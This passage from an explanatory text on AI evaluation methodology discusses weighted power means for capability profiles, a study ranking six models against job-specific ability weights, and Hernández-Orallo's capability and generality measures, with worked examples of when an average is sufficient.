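Here θₖ is the system's level on capability k, and wₖ is the weight from the employees. The exponent p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which lowers the score more for weaknesses, and for very negative values only the weakest capability counts. Suppose the weights are equal, and one system has a level of 9 in language and 1 in planning, while another has 4 in both. The first system scores higher with the ordinary average, 5 to 4, but lower with the geometric mean, 3 to 4. An evaluator should choose p according to the job, because a translator who plans badly may still be useful, while knowing the route well doesn't make up for a driver being unable to see.

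The choice of average hardly mattered in this study. With the geometric mean, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash the second most suitable. Across a wide range of p, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only once, on administrative work at the most lenient setting. One reason is that employees weighted abilities similarly across very different activities, with planning, memory and language near the top for almost all of them. The two leading systems also had their biggest advantages in planning and in integrating information. The other four were so close that their order was uncertain, though GPT-4o mini did best among them at building rapport.

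This is a point in favour of averaging, since 18 sets of weights gave nearly the same ranking. But two systems in the sample were clearly stronger than the others, and the weights reflect what matters to a person doing the job, who may do it quite differently from an AI system. The scores also don't measure whether any system is good enough, because an employee's points reflect how important an ability such as planning is, not how much of it the job requires. Prunty and colleagues also tested the models without tools. All six were weak at object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The researchers point out that a program that monitors the surroundings could do this for them, so the agent a company installs may have a different profile from the model inside it.

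### Capability and generality

A profile with 18 values is hard to compare at a glance. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, proposes summarising a system with two numbers, one for how much it can do and one for how evenly its successes cover the tasks within its reach. The variance of its scores is a simple measure of evenness. An agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on five tasks and one that scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth both average 0.8, but the second's variance is 80 times as large. However, variance also reflects differences in task difficulty, since even a perfectly general agent with limited ability should do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones.

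Hernández-Orallo therefore plots the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, counting each level of difficulty equally, then

spread = √((2H − Ψ) × Ψ)

generality = 1 / spread

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it has an H of half of Ψ, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Missing easy tasks while solving harder ones increases the spread.

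Suppose the two systems answer questions that range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, and B solves the easier half both with and without a calculator. If a question counts as equally difficult in both conditions, A solves half of the questions at every level and B solves all of them up to level 5. Both systems then have a capability of 5 and an average of 0.5.

| | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
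|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |

Generality shows a difference that the average hides. A system can also improve without becoming more specialised. If B learned to solve everything up to level 9, its capability would rise to 9 and its generality would stay infinite.

However, the result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. The evaluator could reasonably rate every question as harder without a calculator. If difficulty ranges from 0 to 5 with a calculator and from 5 to 10 without one, A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing beyond, so its generality is infinite. B solves the easier half of each group, so its generality is only about 0.28. The ranking has reversed, although neither system's answers have changed. A's need for a calculator counts as a limit on its ability on this scale, but as a gap on the other. Low generality is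 therefore a useful warning that an average may conceal something, provided the evaluator can defend the difficulty scale, but it doesn't show where the gap is.

### When an average is enough

An average is the right figure when someone knows the mix of contexts and cares about the total number of successes. If 70% of a company's jobs are short repairs and 30% are long projects, and a system completes 90% of the repairs and 40% of the projects, the company can expect it to complete 75% of all jobs. A profile would not improve that forecast, but it would become useful if the company took on more long projects, or if one failed project cost as much as 50 failed repairs.

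Averages are also less misleading than the examples of A and B suggest, because real systems' scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together, especially when the systems have been prepared equally, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. When one system is far ahead of another, almost any reasonable weights will put it first, and it will often be ahead on every task. The weights matter most when the averages are close, as they are by design in a matched comparison. In the BenchHub study, many pairs of models that nearly tied overall were several points apart in individual subjects. For such systems, it is worth matching the scores in each context that matters, or at least reporting them next to the average.
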